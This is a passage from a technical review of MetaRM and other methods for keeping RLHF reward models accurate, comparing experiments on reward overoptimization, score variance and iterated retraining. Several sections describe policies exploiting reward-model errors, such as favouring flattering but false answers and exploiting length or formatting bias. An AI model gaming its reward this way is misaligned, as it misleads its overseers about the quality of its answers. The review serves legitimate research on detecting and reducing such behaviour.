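Dou and colleagues also plotted the reward and the perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, for ordinary PPO and four rounds of MetaRM on the dialogue data. In round 1, MetaRM's reward curve is nearly the same as ordinary PPO's. In rounds 2 and 3, the reward rises further and the perplexity keeps falling. In round 4, the reward still rises but the perplexity fluctuates, and they conclude that the reward "may not be entirely reliable" in later rounds.

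Comparisons between rounds are shaky even before round 4, because each round has its own reward model, and Wang and colleagues note that absolute scores from different reward models are not comparable. A reward model that spreads its scores more widely could show a larger gain for the same improvement in the answers. Lower perplexity does not clearly indicate improvement either, because text also becomes more predictable when a policy repeats itself, and the diversity figures show that these policies do.

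In round 4, the reward went up, but neither GPT-4 nor the human raters judged the answers better than those from round 3. The reward therefore could not be used to decide when to stop training.

### The missing control

The overlap in round 1 complicates the comparison with PPO. If a round-1 policy is roughly an ordinary PPO policy, then MetaRM's third- or fourth-round policy has had several rounds of training, while the PPO policy it is compared with has had about one. The extra training could explain some or all of MetaRM's lead.

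The published descriptions do not make clear how much extra training the later-round policies received. Wang and colleagues report 2,000 PPO iterations with a batch size of 32, but do not say whether this applies to every round or whether each new round starts from the SFT model or the previous policy. If each round runs for 2,000 iterations and continues from the last, the third-round policy has had 6,000, compared with 2,000 for ordinary PPO. If each 2,000-iteration round starts from the SFT model, both have had 2,000.

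The reference model for the KL penalty is just as unclear. The general formula in the January report uses the SFT model, but the caption to the training curves attributes better rewards to a "dynamic KL penalty term", which the text does not explain. The term could mean a changing coefficient or a reference model that changes from round to round. If the reference model were updated along with the policy, the policy could move further from the SFT model, regardless of what the reward model had learned.

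The obvious control is a run with η = 0 and everything else unchanged, including the number of rounds, PPO iterations per round, starting points and reference models. Retraining on the same labels would produce a broadly similar reward model each time, so this would mainly measure the effect of more PPO. Retraining might also help slightly even without a meta-step, because a new reward model may not share every error that the previous policy had learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, and the models disagreed strongly about some of the pairs.

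A fair test would also compare MetaRM with other ways of adapting the reward model. Dou and colleagues compared it only with SFT, PPO and DPO. Ackermann and colleagues, whose method also reuses the old labels, compared theirs with Reward Learning on Policy, a 2024 method that retrains the reward model with samples from the current policy, which makes it a much closer comparison for MetaRM than DPO.

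The meta-step may still have helped. The policy improved a good deal between rounds 1 and 3, and a better reward model and longer training against the original one are both plausible reasons. The experiments give little basis for choosing between them.

Ranking accuracy on the late policy's answers would help to decide, but the papers do not report it. Dou and colleagues already had people judging answers, so with little extra work they could have checked whether the MetaRM reward model agreed with people more often than the ordinary one did. The pairs from the win-rate tests are not ideal for this check, because one answer in each pair came from a policy trained to score well with the MetaRM reward model.

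### Stated limitations and code

In May 2024, Dou and colleagues named two limitations. The reward model's accuracy fluctuated slightly during training, and they still needed GPT-4 or human raters to find when further rounds stopped helping. The second is a practical drawback for a method meant to save on labelling, because someone has to judge answers after every round, and 100 prompts are too few to detect a small decline. Wang and colleagues had been more critical in January, listing "incomplete and less rigorous evaluation" among the limitations of their whole report, along with a single model size and no new preference data. The AAAI version has no limitations section.

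An independent group could run the missing control, but would probably have to write the code itself. Wang and colleagues state that they released the training code for their report, and the May paper promises code "upon publication". The AAAI version does not link to any code. The README of the group's repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), lists code for PPO and reward model training, but does not mention MetaRM. Its instructions for training a reward model include a starting model and a preference dataset as inputs, but not the unlabelled policy answers that MetaRM also needs. GitPedia's *MOSS RLHF* (2026), an automatic copy of the README from June 2026, still dates the latest news to January 2024.

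The papers also give conflicting settings, so anyone reproducing the method would have to choose between them. The January report describes one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and four sampled answers per prompt on each GPU during PPO. The later papers describe two epochs and 16 answers per prompt but report the same win rates.

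## What the finding says about reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers' true quality stalls or falls. The narrowing of scores that Dou and colleagues observed is a separate problem, and fixing it could make overoptimization worse.

### The gold-model experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual way to study reward overoptimization. A gold reward model labels the preference pairs in place of people, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Researchers can score the policy's answers with both models at any point and see where the scores diverge.

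They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where R is the gain over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gold score rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and then falls. The whole gain is gone at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at a divergence of 20, for example, a policy at 148 would be no better than the one it started from.

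Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. It raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score there. In their setup, then, a stronger penalty helped only by keeping the policy from diverging too far.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a reward model losing its ability to distinguish between responses.

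### Flat scores and wrong scores

Scores that barely differ between answers slow the policy's learning, but only scores that rank worse answers higher can produce the falling part of the gold-score curve. If every answer to a prompt scores 2, the policy learns nothing about quality from that prompt. If a flattering but false answer scores 3 and a true one scores 1, the policy quickly learns to favor the false one and gets worse. On their own, the near-ties that Dou and colleagues describe would slow both overoptimization and useful learning.

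In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton analyze how slowly a policy learns when the reward model gives its answers similar scores. They use the variance of the scores over the policy's answers to one prompt, which is half the quantity in the MetaRM plot. Their main theorem sets a minimum time for a policy to raise its average reward by a fixed amount, and it applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The minimum scales as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance at the start of training. If everything else in the formula stayed the same, an eightfold fall in variance would double the minimum, and a fall in the plotted quantity from 0.6 to 0.2, the outer marks on the MetaRM plot's axis, would raise it by 44%. The actual slowdown could be larger, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

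To test the theorem, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, and used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Each of the several models learned from the policy's own answers, other models' answers, or a mixture of the two. They made one more by compressing the true reward, so that it ranked every pair correctly but left only small gaps between scores. The table gives each reward model's variance and ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers, with all scores on a common scale.

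| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model improved the policy faster than the true reward did. But in longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and could then fall.

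The table also gives some support to Dou and colleagues' explanation of the narrowing. Every row uses answers from the same policy, so the answers were equally varied throughout. Yet the scores from the reward model trained on other models' answers had half the variance of those from the model trained on the policy's own. Unfamiliar answers can evidently reduce the spread of scores even when the answers are no more alike. However, the true reward's variance was lower still, so the narrower spread was closer to the true one, even though the model that produced it ranked the answers less accurately.

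In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four publicly available reward models on several policies. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but its low accuracy in ranking outputs kept this from producing a higher true reward.

### Score scale and the KL penalty

Multiplying every score by a constant c, which widens the spread, changes the quantity that the policy maximises to

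$$c\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(r - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets can change the size of the training steps but not which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by c is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient β by c.

The effect can be large. With enough training, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 0.1, and β is 0.05, the value in the MetaRM experiments. The higher-scoring answer gets 88% of the probability. If the gap is 0.2, that answer gets 98%.

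A wider spread of scores thus lets the policy move further from the SFT model, which helps until the gold score peaks and then speeds up overoptimization. Some of MetaRM's lead over PPO may come from this effect, and ordinary PPO with a smaller β would have gained that part too. Rescaling the scores before PPO would remove the effect, as would comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence.

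### Reweighting the old labels

Later studies tested other ways of keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes. The three closest to the problem are by Ackermann and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025). None of them uses MetaRM as a baseline, so their results are only indirect evidence about MetaRM.

Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM). It keeps the old preference pairs but multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

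$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to write the chosen answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's loss is multiplied by six. With this weighting, the average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on pairs the current policy would have written. This works without new labels because a person's choice between two answers does not depend on which model wrote them. With unlimited data, the method finds the reward model that best fits human choices on the current policy's answers.

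The raw weights are unusable in practice because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens, so the weights vary enormously and a few pairs would dominate. Ackermann and colleagues cap the ratio at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001. No pair then counts more than 0.3% above its normal weight, and a pair that the current policy is e^100 times less likely to write still keeps about 90% of that weight. The theoretical guarantee does not cover weights this close to uniform. The corrected reward model is probably close to one retrained on the old pairs with no weights at all.

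OCRM still did well. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer from the dataset. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows is from a single run. RLP-SPG is the version of Reward Learning on Policy that creates its own preference labels.

| Policy and task | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, three rounds |
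|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

Much of OCRM's gain on summaries seems to come from another change, measuring the KL penalty after each round from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a single-run comparison on Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% and full OCRM won 71.7%. Changing only the KL reference, with the original reward model, raised PPO's win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The comparison has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining 4 points may come from the weights or from retraining alone.

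Ackermann and colleagues also tried PPO with different values of β. The best value improved the gold score but did not match OCRM, even at the same KL divergence, so OCRM does more than weaken the penalty. The improvement from changing β suggests that MetaRM's unexplained "dynamic KL penalty term" could account for a large part of its gain over successive rounds.

RLP-SPG labels the current policy's answers by how much they agree. In Ackermann and colleagues' implementation, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four answers, one of its answers is labelled preferred and one from another group is labelled rejected. The labels therefore favour whatever the policy says most often. RLP-SPG helped in one of the four settings and hurt in the other three, although it had a third less training than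 PPO on the summaries, and its three runs with Pythia 1B varied widely.

### New labels in every round

Wolf and colleagues studied RLHF with fresh labels in every round, the remedy that MetaRM is meant to replace. In each of four rounds, a gold model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and a policy with 410 million parameters then trained against that reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

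In each round, the best configuration trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. At KL divergences above about 200, the first round's policy fell to negative gold scores, while the fourth round's stayed positive. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration.

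MetaRM's win rates also levelled off after three or four rounds, but its reward model received no new preference labels. If fresh labels without human error leave some overoptimization, retraining on old labels is unlikely to remove it. The comparison is loose, because a reward model with 70 million parameters may be too small to imitate the gold model, however many labels it gets.

Four rounds used only about 4,000 new labelled pairs, compared with 161,000 in MetaRM's dialogue data. A few thousand new human labels might therefore help more than MetaRM's extra training step, though people would label less consistently than a gold model does.

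The starting policy for each round, which is not given in the MetaRM papers, also made a large difference. When each round continued from the previous policy and the reward model was trained on a sample of the labels, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimization. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same sampling, restarting each round from the SFT model gave steady improvement.

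### A term that separates the scores

Huang and colleagues try to separate near-identical scores directly. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy predicts its next token. R2M updates a small part of the reward model after every policy step. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair, without anyone labeling them, so the reward model learns partly from its own scores.

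To this they add a term called group reward entropy. For k answers to one prompt,

$$L_{\text{GRE}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\log p_j, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\right)$$

The softmax function turns the standardised scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Minimising the entropy concentrates them on the best-scoring answer.

The entropy term seems to help. Huang and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark. The length-corrected win rate was 28.4% with the ordinary training algorithm, 32.3% with R2M without the entropy term, and 34.5% with full R2M. The term accounts for about a third of R2M's gain, though they give no error bars.

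However, the formula does not reward a wider spread, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The entropy depends only on the pattern of the scores, so it is the same for 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 as for 0, 0, 0 and 10. With four answers, the entropy is 0.79 if one scores above three equal ones, and 1.21 if one scores below three equal ones. The term therefore trains the reward model to pick out a single best answer. This may be useful, but it is different from raising MetaRM's difference function J, so the ablation is at most weak evidence for J.

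Huang and colleagues argue that the term creates no artificial differences. Its gradient is zero when all the standardised scores are equal. When two equally good answers differ in score only because of random noise, each is equally likely to score higher, so the term's effects cancel on average.

The argument about ties applies only to exact ties, because standardising scales up even a tiny difference. The argument about noise assumes that the errors have no pattern, but a reward model with a length bias gives the longer of two equally good answers the higher score almost every time. The entropy term would then strengthen the bias. Huang and colleagues list length, formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit. Length bias did not dominate in their runs, where the Llama policy's answers averaged 2,011 characters with R2M instead of 2,186.

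A simpler variant of R2M updates only the scoring head, the last layer of the reward model, using the model's original scores. With GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, this variant raised the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate from 29.5% to 32.0%. On summaries, it lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%, while full R2M reached 81.0%. A reward model with extra training on existing preference labels did about as badly as the variant, at 66.3%, so the harm may not come from the model learning on its own scores.

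After training with R2M, the reward model's accuracy on a standard preference test set rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Like MetaRM's accuracy curves, these figures do not measure how well the model ranks the policy's answers late in training.

### Reward quality on the policy's own answers

Ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers is easier to measure in mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, made without the key. They then checked all 25,600 answers from the run against the key. Both work for the company that built the reward model.

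A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. If the reward had kept rising while accuracy stalled, it would have overtaken accuracy. This run therefore shows no sign of overoptimization, though it was short.

The results were worse in a separate run on problems that the original model mostly failed. The reward model still ranked answers fairly well, scoring correct ones above incorrect ones 89% of the time, but it overestimated their chance of being correct. Its average estimate was 28%, when only 17% of the answers were correct.

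In the main run, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that in 57% of these groups, the eight answers were either all correct or all wrong. If only the final answer counts, the responses within each of those groups should have received equal scores, and any method that pushed the scores apart would have added false differences.
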